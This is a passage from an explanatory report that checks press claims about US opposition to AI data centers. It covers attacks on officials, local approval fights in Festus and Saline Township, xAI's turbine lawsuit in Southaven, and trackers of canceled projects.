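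The argument about extinction warnings hardly applies to the Indianapolis shooting, because the notes left for Gibson concerned data centers and nothing published about the shooting links it to fears of extinction. WHMI reported that local leaders and community groups from across the political spectrum condemned the attack.

### Whether the violence was isolated

The Journal's phrase "isolated acts of violence" fits what is known about the two attacks. Indianapolis police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", and Axios described it as the first violence in a long and widespread fight over data centers in the county. Nothing in the public record connects it with the attack on Altman's home. The targets and apparent grievances differed, and data centers and electricity bills do not appear in prosecutors' summary of Moreno-Gama's document.

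The Journal left out a third incident. On 12 April, two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people who had allegedly fired shots from a car outside Altman's home. Authorities released them later that week without charges while the investigation continued. The incident can't be counted as anti-AI violence without a known motive, but if investigators found that opposition to AI was behind it, the violence would look less isolated.

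The claim that public anger "spurred" the attacks is less well supported than the claim that they were isolated. Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's server in about 2024, long before the graduation protests and most of the Facebook groups the Journal described. The wider hostility may have encouraged him, but his alleged writings suggest he was already concerned about AI. Gibson's case fits the Journal's account better, because the shooting came within days of a contested local decision.

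Some coverage, such as Fortune's (2026) on 14 April, treated the firebomb attack on Altman's home as a turning point after years in which resistance to AI had looked manageable. But polls, elections and rezoning hearings are better evidence of how opinion has changed than an attack by one person, because they involve far more people. Three incidents in one week can't show whether violence is growing too. To find out, researchers would need to count threats and attacks in the same way over several years and compare the totals with those for other local disputes.

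Even rare attacks can affect how officials behave. Local councilors usually lack the security that a wealthy executive can afford, and a shooting at one councilor's home could make others reluctant to support an unpopular project. But on the evening after the shooting, Gibson stood with other council members and told reporters that he still supported the data center. The judge in San Francisco issued a protective order that forbids Moreno-Gama, if he is ever released, from approaching or contacting Altman, OpenAI or other AI executives.

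In April, organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors who seemed to disregard their constituents' opposition to data centers that they could expect a fight at the next election, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

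## Two towns that fought a data center: Festus, Missouri, and Saline, Michigan

Opponents won a vote in each town, but neither vote stopped the data center. In Festus, voters removed four council members eight days after the council approved an agreement with the developer. In October 2026, the developer still expected to start preliminary work in November. In Saline Township, the elected board refused to rezone the land. The developer sued, the board settled, and construction is under way.

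### How a data center gets approved

The order varies between states and some steps overlap, but a large project usually goes through most of the following.

1. The developer chooses a site near high-capacity power lines and buys the land, or signs an option to buy it if the approvals come through. Developers often ask landowners and local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which bar them from naming the company or describing its plans. This keeps sellers from raising their prices, but residents can't object to a project they haven't heard of. They can sometimes get officials' emails later under open-records laws.

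2. Farmland usually needs rezoning for industry. A planning commission makes a recommendation, residents speak at a hearing, and an elected council or township board votes. Residents have the most influence here, because the officials answer to them and can refuse. In Michigan, voters can also petition for a referendum on a rezoning that a township board has approved, as Saline Township's attorney explained at a meeting covered by The Sun Times News (2025).

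3. A planning commission checks the site plan, meaning the layout of buildings, roads and drainage, against existing rules. It has much less freedom to refuse a plan that meets them. House (2026), in *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center*, described such a vote as the last major permitting hurdle for a one-gigawatt Google project near Detroit's airport.

4. The local government may negotiate an agreement on taxes, other payments, and limits on noise or water use. Residents can speak before the vote, but the land may already have the right zoning by then.

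5. The electric utility may need the state utility commission to approve a special power contract. Anyone can send a comment. Only parties to a contested case can question witnesses and challenge evidence, and the commission doesn't always hold one.

6. Environmental agencies issue permits, for example for filling wetlands or running backup generators. They also take public comments, but only on the effects that the permit covers.

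7. Either side can sue, at almost any stage. Residents often argue that officials broke procedural rules, while developers argue that a refusal was illegal.

### How Festus approved its data center

Festus is a city of about 12,000 people half an hour south of St. Louis. CRG, the real estate arm of the construction company Clayco, plans to build a data center there on about 360 acres and have another company run it. CRG's previous proposal, in nearby St. Charles, ended with a yearlong moratorium, according to NPR Illinois' *After data center support, voters in a Missouri town oust incumbent council* (2026).

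CRG was talking to Festus officials by August 2025, about two months before news of the project began to emerge. According to a timeline in Leader Publications' *No plans yet submitted for proposed Festus data center project*, residents learned this in December from emails they obtained under Missouri's Sunshine Law, which covers public records and meetings. Council members had met CRG's representatives in groups too small to form a quorum so the meetings could stay private. Greg Camp, then the city administrator, acknowledged that this was the purpose and said such meetings were not unusual.

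Officials also discussed how much attention their plans would attract. In a 1 October text message, one suggested that drivers passing a notice about annexing the land "may think it's a construction sign", according to NPR Illinois' *Data center opposition group sues Missouri city and proposed developer* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone in the city government had signed a confidentiality agreement.

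The council had made the most important decisions before the emails came out. Between 27 October and 24 November, it voted unanimously to adopt rules for data centers, annex about 240 acres and rezone about 370 acres for industry. More than 100 people came to the rezoning meeting, Leader Publications reported. Most opposed the project, and many had to watch from the lobby or outside.

Opponents then sought a public vote on a ten-year ban on data center projects, giving the council a petition with 1,400 signatures in February. The city replied that it could not put the question on the ballot because Festus had never adopted a procedure for citizens' initiatives.

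On 30 March the council met in the high school gym to vote on a development agreement with CRG. All 27 residents who spoke were against it, according to Leader Publications' *Council OKs data center agreement*. Several accused the city of secrecy. One asked for environmental studies before any digging, and a beekeeper worried about pollinators. At an opposition meeting the day before, people had also talked about electricity and water rates, noise, health and property values. The council approved the agreement six to two.

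The city's case was mostly financial. Brian Malone, the city attorney, told the crowd that the agreement would bring in $1.3 billion over its lifetime. About $800 million would go to all the local taxing districts over 25 years as property tax and payments in lieu of taxes, including $89 million for the city. CRG would pay the city another $40 million over ten years and up to $5 million for a firehouse. Most of the rest would come from a tax on the data center's utility use, starting at $8 million a year and reaching $22 million in 2031.

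Those sums are very large for a city of this size, but some are less certain than others. By these figures, the utility tax makes up roughly $460 million of the total, and it depends on someone using the power. CRG had not named a company to operate the data center. Payments in lieu of taxes usually replace taxes that a local government has agreed to waive, and Malone's total does not subtract any taxes the districts gave up.

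Malone estimated that the agreement would create 150 jobs, with average wages above the county's. In November, CRG had predicted 200 to 300 permanent jobs and an average of more than 1,000 union construction jobs over several years, according to Leader Publications.

Some residents found the city's case persuasive. At another council meeting, a man who worked in construction argued that power costs would probably rise wherever companies built data centers, so Festus might as well collect the revenue, according to The Jefferson Review's *Festus City Council Meeting Draws Packed Crowd and Heated Debate*.

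Malone's second argument may have mattered more to a hesitant council member. He said CRG didn't need the agreement to build, because the city's existing ordinances allowed a data center on the site. If the council voted no, the city would lose the environmental restrictions it had negotiated, and the neighbors would lose an offer to buy their homes. This was a reasonable case for voting yes in March, but it also shows how little the council had left to decide by the time it heard from most opponents.

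### The April election

On 7 April all four incumbents on the ballot lost to candidates who opposed the project. They lost by 30 percentage points or more, according to The Western Journal's *Missouri Incumbents Voted Out a Week After Ignoring Public Pressure*. Turnout surged, as Tomich (2026) reported in *Missouri town fires half its city council over data center deal*.

In the text published in To Vima, the Journal says voters ousted four council members "a week after they approved" the data center. That is wrong about Brian Wehner, who voted against the March agreement but had supported earlier steps, including the rezoning. His defeat suggests that voters also held those earlier votes against the council, or that some wanted every incumbent out.

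Dan Moore, one of the winners, attributed the result to anger about secrecy and a feeling that the council ignored complaints, as well as to the project itself. Opponents often brought up a released document in which city officials called them "uneducated". Local reporters recorded few objections to AI itself, so the result is better evidence of hostility to this data center and the city's handling of it than of hostility to the technology.

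Mayor Sam Richards, who was not up for election, told the radio station KMOX that a "vocal minority" had worked hard at knocking on doors and that he was still not convinced most citizens opposed the data center. His view is hard to defend. A motivated group can seem stronger than it is when few people vote, but turnout was up and the margins were wide.

### What the new council could change

The newcomers took four of the council's eight seats. Staci Templeton, who had voted against the agreement, resigned on 13 April. That left the project's declared opponents with a nominal majority of four to three over the members who had voted for it.

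In June, the council considered petitions to recall Richards and the three remaining supporters. The county clerk had certified the signatures, but Malone advised that the petitions were legally insufficient because they complained of poor transparency without alleging an unlawful act. Allen McCarthy, one of the newcomers, voted with the incumbents, and the council rejected the recalls four to three, according to Leader Publications' *Festus City Council derails recalls*. One member abstained from the vote on his own recall, and Richards broke the tie. People in the audience shouted insults at McCarthy, who declined to explain his vote.

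McCarthy may only have been following legal advice. But the council later helped the project in other ways. On 24 August a majority approved more annexations connected with it (Carbery, 2026, *Festus approves more data center-related annexations*). On 28 September the council authorized an agreement with an engineering firm to begin improving the water system for the data center (Carbery, *City Council OKs engineering work tied to data center development*). Richards had no plans to put a proposed moratorium on the council's agenda "at this time" (Carbery, *Festus mayor has no plans to place data center project moratorium*).

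Even a united majority would have risked a lawsuit by canceling the agreement with CRG, because Richards had signed it before the election. If Malone was right that CRG could build without the agreement, canceling it would also have removed the protections without stopping the project. To stop construction, the council would probably have had to undo the November rezoning or find grounds to reject the detailed plans that CRG still had to submit.

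The election may have influenced the design. On 29 June CRG showed city officials a version with wider setbacks, landscaped banks of earth and closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. The company said it had been responding to community concerns. CRG (2026) also called the plan "meaningfully smaller" than the city's ordinance permits. That compares it with the legal maximum, so it isn't clear how much smaller it is than what CRG originally had in mind.

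The opponents' best remaining chance is probably in court, where, unlike in an election, they can challenge how the city made its decisions. The day after the election, the group Wake Up JeffCo and several neighbors of the site sued the city and CRG. Their lawyer, Steve Jeffery, argues that officials broke the Sunshine Law by meeting in small groups. Carbery reports in *Data center summary judgment hearing set* that a hearing on whether to decide the case without a trial is due on 10 December.

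CRG has not waited for the result. On 15 October its president, Chris McKee, said preliminary work was tentatively on target to begin in November (Carbery, 2026, *Data center work tentatively on tap; CRG president gives Festus project update*). It is unclear whether the work began then.

### Who refused the Saline data center

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor. Related Digital, a developer launched by the real estate firm Related Companies, proposed a 250-acre data center campus there on 575 acres of farmland. The campus is for Oracle and OpenAI and is part of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Reports in 2025 put its cost at $7 billion, but by May 2026 most put it at $16 billion.

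Saline's township board refused the rezoning by four votes to one on 10 September 2025, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Treasurer Jennifer Zink said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the fire department was not prepared for it. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, wrote that construction began weeks after residents voted against the project, but residents never voted on it.

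Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued. They accused the township of "exclusionary zoning", which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate use of land, and asked the court to stop the township from interfering with the project, according to Planet Detroit (2025). The township was vulnerable to this argument because it had no industrial areas, so it couldn't say that it allowed industry elsewhere.

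The board's lawyers also warned that the plaintiffs might later demand money. They mentioned a $50 million judgment against a community in northern Michigan, though the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called such outcomes rare. A judgment of that size would have come to about $22,000 per resident of Saline Township.

At the start of October, the board voted to settle. Supervisor Jim Marion was the only member opposed, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. He told Inside Climate News in *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court* that he had wanted to fight the case and deal with a loss if it came. Lucas told residents not to take the vote as support for the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). He described the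 choice as accepting the project on negotiated terms or risking something worse.

The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court can enforce as its own order. It limits noise to 55 decibels, protects part of the site from development and requires money for dismantling the facility at the end of its life. It also bans evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water. Tim Bruneau, a resident, pointed out that other cooling methods use more electricity, and a University of Michigan report supports that. Bruneau thought the township should have demanded far more money or refused to settle.

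It's impossible to know whether the township would have won. Lucas argued that a loss would have left it with a data center and none of these protections. According to Planet Detroit, he also said that even a victory would not have guaranteed that the land stayed as it was.

### Why residents could not force a vote

Once the board had settled, residents had few ways to intervene. Some asked for a referendum like one in nearby Augusta Township. Lucas explained that voters can use a referendum to challenge a board's approval of a rezoning, but Saline's board had refused the rezoning, and a referendum can't overturn a consent judgment. The board's refusal had unintentionally left residents with less power than an approval would have.

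On 14 January 2026, the board formally rezoned the land for industry, as the court had ordered, which meant a referendum might be possible. Two weeks later it voted 5–0 to change the zoning back to agriculture, which ended that chance, according to The Sun Times News (2026). The change was meant to keep the land agricultural if the data center ever closed. Township attorney David Landry said the project could go ahead under the consent judgment whatever the zoning, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026).

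Kathryn Haushalter, who lives 256 yards from the site, went to court, alleging that the board had violated Michigan's Open Meetings Act by voting in secret to settle. Planet Detroit reported that the township said the vote was public and a clerical error in the records made it look otherwise, and that a judge refused to let Haushalter intervene in the settled case. By then, she and other residents had filed a separate complaint.

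### The Saline power contract

On 3 November 2025 the utility DTE Electric asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two special contracts with Green Chile Ventures, a subsidiary of Oracle, to supply the data center with electricity. Insurance Journal's *Michigan Regulators Approve State’s First Hyperscale Data Center* (2025) reported that the data center would draw up to 1,383 megawatts and raise demand on DTE's system by 25%.

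DTE asked for "ex parte" approval, which meant the commission would decide without a contested hearing. The commission did let the public comment. More than 5,000 people wrote in, and over 800 attended a virtual hearing, according to Mathews (2025) in *MPSC Approves DTE’s Application To Service Saline Data Center*.

Ndubisi Okoye, the Detroit muralist whom the Journal interviewed, was one of those who wrote to the commission. "Do not bring that here ever!" he said. But the commissioners were deciding only whether the contracts were reasonable and in the public interest, not whether Michigan should have data centers. Comments like his could have little effect, however many people sent them.

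The commission approved the contracts on 18 December with extra conditions. The most important is that DTE must cover any cost of serving the data center that it can't recover from Green Chile, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission (2025). DTE must also report quarterly on the data center's power demand and annually on Green Chile's finances. Green Chile will pay for new battery storage over 15 years. The commissioners accepted DTE's forecast that the deal would save other ratepayers $300 million a year, Bridge Michigan reported.

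Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected that the commission had "fast-tracked" a secret application. She said she could not judge whether the conditions would work because passages in the public version of the contracts were blacked out (Michigan Attorney General, 2025). Dan Scripps, who chairs the commission, replied that it had reviewed all the hidden material (Planet Detroit, 2025). That is some reassurance that the regulators knew what they were approving, but nobody outside the commission could check their reasoning.

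Nessel asked for a rehearing, but the three commissioners, all appointees of Governor Gretchen Whitmer, unanimously refused on 27 March 2026, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). They found that she and the other petitioners lacked standing, or the legal right to bring the challenge, according to T&D World's *Michigan Public Service Commission Approves Six Energy Storage Projects Totaling 1,332 MW*.

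### Construction in Saline

It is unclear exactly when work began. Related Digital planned to start in the fall of 2025, and Fortune described construction as under way before the official ground-breaking on 1 June 2026. Jackson (2026) reported in *Company leaders optimistic “responsible development” of Saline data center will set example* that Whitmer and OpenAI's Sam Altman attended the ground-breaking, where state and company leaders presented the project as a model for others, built with union labor and accompanied by job training. Obando (2026) reported in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* that about 700 union tradespeople will work on the campus.

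Whitmer's appearance drew a wave of online criticism, though it was unclear whether this would matter offline, Saliby (2026) wrote in *Gov. Whitmer faces online criticism for Saline data center event*. In September Oracle promised to pay its own electricity costs and said the cooling system would need to be filled with water only once, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026). On 2 October John James, the Republican candidate for governor, spoke outside the site, Jackson (2026) reported in *Governor’s race hits Saline Township, site of massive data center project*.

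### What the two towns were promised

Saline Township got less money than Festus was offered. Related Digital agreed to pay $4 million to preserve farmland, $2 million for community projects and $8 million for area fire services. It also predicted tax revenue of at least $1.6 million a year for the township through 2039 and $8 million a year for area schools. The Festus project had a much lower announced cost, but its property tax and payments in lieu of taxes alone would average $32 million a year across all the local districts.

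Different tax rules probably explain part of the gap. Saline's weaker bargaining position may also contribute, because its board negotiated as the defendant in a lawsuit, while Festus was dealing with a developer that wanted the city's cooperation. But Saline's money is more certain, because Oracle's subsidiary has signed the power contracts and construction has begun, whereas the Festus project still had no named operator in June.

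The opponents also faced different obstacles. In Festus, most of the pressure came after the council had rezoned the land, and the election replaced only half of its members. Saline's board refused in time, but the township's zoning left it open to a lawsuit it was afraid to fight. Lucas thought other communities might be better able to resist, since many already have land set aside for industry.

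## The dispute over xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Opponents of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, say it built a power plant near homes in Southaven, Mississippi, without the air permits that federal law requires, a more specific complaint than those made in Festus and Saline Township. On 30 October 2026 a federal judge rejected the company's main defense and let the NAACP's lawsuit continue, though she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. Justin Pearson, who made opposition to xAI central to his campaign for Congress, lost in November.

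### Why xAI generates its own power

xAI's Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, train and run its chatbot, Grok. A utility may take years to build the lines and power stations that data centers of this size need. A company that brings in its own gas turbines can start sooner. Speed seems to matter a great deal to xAI, which boasts on its website of "outpacing every estimate", according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026).

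The Southaven turbines sit on trailers. Our Tupelo reported that they are meant to run until xAI finishes a permanent gas plant, for which the state approved permits in March 2026. President Trump has encouraged data centers that can't get enough power from the grid to build their own plants, according to *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry’s Illegal Pollution* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP in the case.

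On-site generation also puts the exhaust close to people. The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, as well as fine particles, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

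### The permits at issue

Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting national air quality standards. Once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. Mississippi's plan requires a permit before anyone builds a new stationary source of common air pollutants, unless a listed exemption applies.

The rules are stricter for a plant that could emit 250 tons a year or more of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Its owner must show through modeling that the plant won't push pollution above the national standards. The owner must also install the best controls the regulator considers achievable given their cost, and the public can comment on the application. Separate rules cover plants that could emit 10 tons a year of a single hazardous pollutant, such as formaldehyde.

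Mississippi does not require permits for "mobile sources", and xAI says its turbines qualify. The NAACP replies that the term covers vehicles and equipment that pollute while moving, such as cars and trains. Under federal emission rules, a turbine that stays in place while operating is stationary, even if it is mounted on a vehicle "for portability". The plaintiffs emphasize that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. They also point to the concrete pads under the turbines as a sign that xAI expects to use the site for a long time.

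### From Memphis to Southaven

The permit dispute began in 2025 at Colossus 1, near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood of Memphis. According to the NAACP, residents fought the pollution from turbines that xAI was running there without permits. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a statement by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, that xAI installed and operated at least 35 turbines "at the Colossus site" without the necessary permits.

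xAI then used a similar approach less than ten miles away, across the state line. Its subsidiary MZX Tech bought the Southaven site in July 2025. On 25 July an xAI vice president told Mississippi's environmental regulator about the planned turbines. The regulator answered four days later that they would not need permits. It considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months, Stan (2026) reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

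The first three turbines were on the site by 1 August. Aerial photographs showed 18 at the end of October and at least 27 in early January. The NAACP gave formal notice in February 2026 that it intended to sue, and filed the lawsuit on 14 April.

On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). By then xAI had added six more turbines, for a total of 33, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Court filings put the number at 57 by mid-May, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

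### What is known about the pollution

The NAACP estimated how much the first 27 turbines could emit in a year.

| Pollutant | Estimated potential emissions (tons a year) | Level at which stricter rules apply (tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1,700 | 250 |
| Carbon monoxide | 580 | 250 |
| Fine particles | 180 | 250 |
| Formaldehyde | 19 | 10 |

These figures are the plaintiffs' calculations of the plant's potential emissions, not measurements. Actual emissions are lower when turbines are idle. On 31 October 2025, Steve Jones and the group SouthWings took thermal images of the plant that showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. One flight can't show how often the turbines run over a year. But the permit rules depend on potential emissions, so idle turbines would not by themselves exempt the plant.

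The estimate for nitrogen oxides is nearly seven times the threshold, so only a large error would change the legal result. The plaintiffs have since raised the emissions they allege to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The growth of the plant probably explains much of the increase.

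xAI does use some pollution controls. According to the NAACP, 14 of the first 27 turbines have selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The other 13 are larger, provide about 63% of the plant's capacity and rely on water injection instead. Earthjustice says the best available technology would cut emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 90%.

The NAACP says in its complaint that monitors in Memphis and in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, have recorded ozone above the federal standard for several years. The American Lung Association gave both DeSoto County and Shelby County, which includes Memphis, an F for ozone in 2024. DeSoto County received failing grades for ozone and particle pollution in 2026.

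These readings show that people were already breathing polluted air, which makes any additional pollution more concerning, but they don't measure how much the turbines have added. The number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County had been rising since 2019, six years before the first turbine arrived. The association's grades also use readings from earlier years, so even the 2026 grades probably reflect little or no pollution from the plant.

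Ozone is hard to trace to one source because it forms in the air, partly from car and truck exhaust. A better test would measure nitrogen oxides upwind and downwind of the plant and compare the difference with hourly records of which turbines were running. That would still show only exposure, not illness. Asthma has many causes, so a study of the plant's health effects would need to follow many people for years.

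### How the company and officials defended the turbines

xAI argued that it had relied on the Mississippi regulator's view that the turbines needed no permits. Its lawyers also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional, Bot Mutiny reported. The state supported the company, arguing that the case threatened its ability to regulate its own environment, according to Hardiman, in *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven turbines*.

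According to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), Governor Tate Reeves wrote that xAI's $20 billion investment in the state would create thousands of jobs and keep electricity rates from rising for other customers. He said shutting down the turbines would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to the state's economy.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, said in a sworn declaration that the government version of Grok provides "critical support" to the armed forces and that they had used it in recent attacks on Iran.

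The economic and military arguments bear on whether a judge should shut the plant down, not on whether the turbines needed permits. A court considering an injunction weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. In the injunction brief published by Earthjustice (2026), the NAACP argues that both favor stopping the turbines.

### The lawsuit so far

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. For most violations they must give 60 days' notice, and they can't sue if the federal or state government is already pursuing its own case in court. On 15 June the Justice Department instead asked to join the NAACP's case and have it dismissed for good, in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, later backed the request, according to *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026). But the EPA had ruled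 that such turbines need permits before they can run, according to Earthjustice.

If the government could end any such lawsuit, citizens could enforce the law only against polluters the administration was willing to see punished. Judge Debra M. Brown ruled on 19 October that the Justice Department could join the case but could not end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP that asks the court to declare that the department has the power to end such suits, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). It is unclear whether the court has ruled on that claim.

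On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP may sue, and that citizen suits are constitutional. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position but said that position did not bind the court, Stan reported.

The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes this as a ruling that the plant "likely violated" the state's air regulations. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has owned xAI since February. Brown formally decided only that the case could continue, but without the exemption for mobile sources, xAI will find it much harder to explain why it had no permits.

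On 22 November, that ruling was still the latest update on Earthjustice's page about the case, so Brown seems not to have decided yet whether xAI is liable or whether to stop the turbines.

A shutdown would probably hurt xAI more than a fine. The company told the court that losing the turbines would significantly disrupt its AI services, according to an August story on Webull. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, which is little compared with a $20 billion investment. The total could be much larger if the court found many violations.

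### A complaint about one place

The NAACP is asking the court to stop the plant unless xAI gets the permits, installs better controls and pays penalties. In principle, xAI could do all of this and keep Colossus 2 running, so the lawsuit is not a case against AI or data centers in general. Its demands are more limited than a moratorium, and a court can test them against written rules, which it can't do with a general dislike of the technology.

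The people in the complaint describe changes to their daily lives. A nurse who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night because of the noise. A couple who live about five and a half miles away invite relatives over less often, partly because one spouse's mother has asthma. Robert Tipton Jr., who leads the NAACP's DeSoto County branch, has had sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that affects the lungs, for about 30 years. He told Earthjustice he wants strict guidelines for the plant and wants xAI to follow them.

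The campaign also has a longer history than most of the protests the Journal described. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) places it in a much older struggle over who benefits from industrial development and who lives with the pollution. Black-led groups in Memphis, including Memphis Community Against Pollution and Young, Gifted & Green, challenged xAI over pollution and the lack of public oversight. The NAACP treats pollution as a civil rights issue. About 39% of residents in Southaven and more than half in neighboring Horn Lake are Black.

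This history makes Memphis weaker evidence of a sudden turn against AI. Many of the same people would probably have objected to a chemical plant with similar emissions. But the turbines are there because of AI, and the rush to build data centers has given long-standing environmental campaigns a new target.

### Pearson's campaign for Congress

Pearson, a Democrat in the Tennessee House, helped lead the fight against xAI in Memphis. He was already nationally known. In 2023 he was one of three members who faced an expulsion vote after a gun control protest inside the legislature, according to the Associated Press's *Republican Brent Taylor wins election to U.S. House* (2026).

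He won the Democratic primary for Tennessee's 9th Congressional District on 6 August (Democratic National Committee, 2026). In November he lost to Brent Taylor, a Republican state senator. The Associated Press did not call the race until the Thursday after the election, which suggests it was fairly close or counting was slow.

The new district boundaries probably mattered most. The new map split up the old district, which had a Black majority and was centered on Memphis. The seat now leans Republican, and Trump had endorsed Taylor, according to Hallelujah 95.5's *Tennessee Votes, Justin Pearson Wins In Redrawn District* (2026). Taylor won even though he admitted an "indiscretion" in the last days of the campaign, after a report that he had sent unsolicited nude photographs of himself. West (2026), in *Republican Brent Taylor Wins 9th Congressional District Seat*, also noted a "groundswell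 of support" for Pearson.

It's hard to tell whether opposing xAI helped Pearson. The Associated Press did not mention the company in its report of his defeat. According to Mahoney, voters elsewhere rejected data centers in nearly every local ballot measure that day, but none of those measures was in Tennessee. Comparing Pearson's vote with that of other Democrats in the same precincts would be a better guide.

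Pearson told the Journal in May that voters in Republican Southaven shared the concerns of many of his Democratic constituents. The result also can't be used to test that claim, because Southaven is in Mississippi and its residents could not vote for him.

A second lawsuit is the best evidence for his claim. In June, residents accused xAI and SpaceX of ruining their community's "small-town charm" with a noisy power plant that lowered their home values, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, saying they rest on "flawed legal theories".

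Pearson's claim is plausible because noise and home values commonly concern people of any party. But the lawsuit isn't evidence of how its plaintiffs vote, and many people in Southaven are not Republicans. Only a survey of DeSoto County that recorded respondents' party could show how widely Republicans there share these concerns. Reeves, the state's Republican governor, has sided with xAI.

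## How many data centers were blocked, delayed or banned

Both trackers behind the Journal's figures show local opposition stopping or delaying more data centers in 2026 than in 2025. The amount of investment it has stopped is much less clear, because developers' announcements are unreliable and the trackers count different outcomes. Construction has continued at a record pace, and most local bans don't affect projects due to open soon. A long statewide pause in a market as large as Texas would be a more serious threat, mainly to data centers planned for 2028.

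### Who keeps the counts

A local government blocks a project by refusing to approve it. A lawsuit or a postponed vote may only delay it, and a developer may cancel it. The trackers combine these outcomes in different ways, so their totals can't be added together.

Data Center Watch, the 10a Labs project that supplied the Journal's figure of 48, counts projects that local opposition blocked or delayed. It has tracked them since 2023, according to Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives headline totals for free, but readers have to buy a longer report to check which projects were counted. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's newest totals, for the second quarter of 2026.

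Heatmap Pro, a paid service, counts only cancellations that followed local opposition. It finds them through a continuous survey of public officials, regulatory filings and local media, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). In its review of 2025, water use was the most common complaint, raised in more than 40% of contested projects, Gizmodo reported.

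Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, runs a third tracker. It counts projects stopped by community opposition (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Of the 16 it found in the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Announced value | Average | Reported by |
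|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion | Fortune |
| | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | Data Center Watch |
| | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap Pro (canceled) | 2023 | 2 | Not given | | Gizmodo |
| | 2024 | 6 | Not given | | Gizmodo |
| | 2025 | 25 | Not given | | Gizmodo |
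| | First quarter of 2026 | 20 | Not given | | The Journal |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | | Heatmap |
| Relae (stopped) | Third quarter of 2025 | 7 | Not given | | Johnson |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion | McLaren |

Data Center Watch's count fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026, while Heatmap found that cancellations were speeding up by the third quarter. Both could be right, because they cover different months and a developer whose project stalled in the winter may not give up on it until summer.

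*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) says in its headline that setbacks in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded those of the whole previous year. That is true of the number of projects but not of their value.

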